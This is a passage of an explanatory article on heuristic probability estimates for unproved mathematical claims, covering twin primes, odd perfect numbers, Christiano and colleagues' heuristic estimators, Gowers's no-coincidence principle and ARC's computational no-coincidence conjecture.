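| 2 | 2 | 12,494 |
| 2, 3 | 3/4 | 9,370 |
| 2, 3, 5 | 15/16 | 8,785 |
| 2, 3, 5, 7 | 35/36 | 8,541 |
| All | – | 8,248 |

The true number is 8,169. The correction for 2 is valid, but on its own it increases the error from 1,922 to 4,325. Christiano and colleagues therefore do not require every new argument to improve the estimate. They expect that someone who chooses arguments to mislead an estimator will usually succeed.

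Even a good estimate can be wrong by chance. The corrected estimate for the number of pairs between 10,000 and 10,100 is about 1.6, but there are four. If pairs occurred at random, four or more would appear about 7% of the time. An estimate can also be wrong because nobody has noticed a relation. For example, the first argument above predicts, with probability 1, that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 1, because it ignores the fact that one of any two neighbouring numbers is even. The probabilities account for chance but not for the risk of such an oversight.

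### An estimate for odd perfect numbers

This method can assign a probability to the claim about odd perfect numbers. Let σ(N) be the sum of all divisors of N, including N itself. N is perfect if σ(N) = 2N. Since σ(N) is usually a small multiple of N, a first guess is that σ(N) equals 2N with probability about 1/N. The sum of 1/N over all odd N is infinite, so from this guess we would expect infinitely many odd perfect numbers.

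Euler found a relation that reverses this conclusion. If q is an odd prime, σ(qᵉ) = 1 + q + … + qᵉ is a sum of e + 1 odd numbers, so it is even only if e is odd. The product of these factors is σ(N), which must be twice an odd number. Exactly one prime p therefore has an odd exponent, and N = pᵃm² for some m that p does not divide. The condition for N to be perfect becomes

σ(pᵃ)·σ(m²) = 2pᵃm²

Since p does not divide σ(pᵃ), pᵃ must be the exact power of p in σ(m²). For each m, this leaves on the order of log m choices of p, and p determines a. Each choice satisfies the equation with probability about 1/m². The sum of (log m)/m² over all m is finite. If mathematicians have excluded every N up to 10³⁰⁰, then m is at least about 10⁷⁵, and the expected number of remaining odd perfect numbers is below 10⁻⁷⁰. Another unnoticed relation could overturn this estimate too.

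### Requirements for an estimator

Christiano and colleagues want a program that handles such arguments without anyone having to judge which independence assumptions are reasonable. They ask for six properties:

- The estimate of a constant is that constant.
- The estimate of aX + bY is a times the estimate of X plus b times the estimate of Y.
- Anyone who can prove that X ≥ 0 can give the estimator an argument that keeps its estimate of X at 0 or above.
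- Irrelevant arguments make no difference.
- Repeating or reordering arguments makes no difference.
- If no argument relates X and Y, the estimate of XY is the product of their estimates.

They had no exact definition of "irrelevant" or "relates" and knew of no estimator with all six properties. One simple candidate uses the midpoint between the best proven bounds. Suppose A and B are each 0 or 1, but nobody can prove anything else about them. The candidate estimates each of AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B) as 1/2. These estimates add up to 2, but the four products always add up to 1. A more elaborate candidate tracks the correlations identified in arguments, but it can give a negative estimate for the square of a real number.

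The objection about finite sets of questions also applies here, because an estimator can pass any finite set of test cases if its code contains the answers. Christiano and colleagues suggest keeping some test cases private or requiring the estimator to be simple.

They also explain why logical induction does not meet their aim. It would not change its probability for the twin prime conjecture when given the argument above, though it could eventually learn to rely on such arguments from their record of success.

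### Unpredictable errors

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) adds the principle that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. In one example, Y is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102, …, √120. Before any calculation, each digit has an expected value of 4.5, so the estimate is 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5. After all twenty digits have been proved, the estimate is 78, the correct sum. Before seeing the first proof, the estimator should expect its next estimate to be 90, because if it expected 90.3, it should already have changed its current estimate.

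Let G(Y | Π) be the estimate of Y given a set of arguments Π. The property of iterated estimation is

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′)

whenever Π′ is part of Π. A second property, error orthogonality, is

G((Y − G(Y | Π))·G(X | Π₁) | Π₂) = 0

whenever Π₁ and Π₂ are parts of Π. It resembles Kosoy and Appel's orthogonality condition, with the estimator's own guess in place of an average over questions. This removes the need for a distribution, but it makes the estimator the judge of its own errors. An estimator could pass by treating expressions that contain G as a special case and returning whatever value the equations require.

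The 2024 paper therefore also considers an objective version. Given a distribution over expressions Y, an estimator f is accurate with respect to a predictor X if E[(Y − f(Y))·X] = 0. Someone must choose the distribution, which brings back the reference-class problem. Accuracy can also be infeasible. For the expected product of jointly normal random variables, computing an accurate linear estimator is #P-hard (at least as hard as counting the certificates of any NP problem), even for a small set of simple predictors. Approximate accuracy is feasible under certain assumptions about the predictors, but the general case is open.

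### Coincidences and reasons

Gowers argues that when mathematicians call an unproved statement probable, they are judging whether certain reasons exist. His no-coincidence principle is that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. For example, if the digits of π contained only finitely many 7s, there would have to be a reason. Mathematicians believe π is normal because such a reason seems very unlikely to exist.

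This kind of judgment can be sensible and still turn out wrong. The number e^(π√163) is within 10⁻¹² of a whole number because it equals 640,320³ + 744 plus some extremely small terms. Gowers considers it perfectly reasonable for someone who does not know the relevant number theory to bet that it isn't so close to one.

Gowers interprets "there is probably no reason" as a claim that few coincidences of a certain kind have a reason. Which kind a person has in mind depends on what they know. For example, (1 + √2)³⁰ may look like an arbitrary expression, but adding (1 − √2)³⁰, which is about 3 × 10⁻¹², gives a whole number. Someone who knows this pattern will put the expression in a different reference class from someone who doesn't. His account explains how mathematicians choose a reference class, but they still have to choose one.

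The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns the idea into an exact conjecture about reversible circuits, which rearrange the strings of 3n bits. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. There are 2²ⁿ such inputs. Under a random rearrangement, each has a probability of about 2⁻ⁿ of giving such an output, so the probability that none does is about

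(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ)

For n = 10, this is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. A circuit that flips every bit has the property because it turns the final zeros into ones.

The conjecture is that some polynomial-time verifier can check explanations of this property. The verifier must accept some polynomial-length explanation for every circuit that has the property, and reject every explanation for 99% of random circuits. If it had to reject every explanation for every circuit without the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP.

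An earlier version of the conjecture used circuits that output 1 on every input. A verifier could meet that version's requirements by testing a few random inputs, without any explanation, and many random circuits have a constant output. The Alignment Research Center hopes to use explanations of this general kind to understand how neural networks behave. It expects that the current conjecture, if true, cannot be proved in ZFC, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by chance.

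*Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) starts from a slightly weaker version of the conjecture, in which the 99% refers only to random circuits without the property. It proves that this version implies arbitrarily stronger ones under an extra assumption, which a commenter saw no reason to believe.

Description length offers a way to decide which coincidences need an explanation. Hilton, a co-author of the 2024 paper, points out that 10 bits can specify about a thousand possibilities. If a property occurs 1% of the time, about ten of those possibilities should have it by chance, and these need no explanation.

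In their 2022 paper, Christiano and colleagues use a similar count to set a bound for single statements. Suppose a set of arguments brings the probability of a true k-bit statement below ε·2⁻ᵏ, and no further arguments can raise it above that level, even temporarily. For a well-calibrated estimator, the expected number of such statements, counting all lengths, is at most ε. A single true 40-bit statement stuck at 10⁻¹⁸ would therefore be strong evidence against an estimator, since ε is then about one in a million. This test doesn't require an asymptotic limit or a sequence of questions. But it depends on the language that determines k, and in general nobody can check that no further argument would raise the probability above the threshold.

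### What counts as a mistake

Gowers's 7% is not a mistake under any of these approaches just because 1,006,441 turned out to be prime, but the approaches differ on what else could make it a mistake.

| Approach | What counts as a mistake | Is 7% for 1,006,441 a mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| Benford tests | Probabilities that do not converge to a pattern's frequency of truth | No, because one answer does not affect convergence |
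| Optimal estimators | An average error that some efficient predictor beats by more than the permitted shortfall | No, because one size does not affect the limit |
| Explicit finite bounds | An average error that some predictor beats by more than a stated amount within a stated time | Not by itself, but giving 7% to every number of this size is, if there is time to test for divisibility by 2 |
| Heuristic estimators | Ignoring a relevant argument or accepting a spurious one | Not if the prime number theorem is the only argument given, but yes once someone points out that the number is odd |
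| Gowers's account | Misjudging how often statements of this kind have a reason to be true | Not for someone who knows only how he chose the digits |
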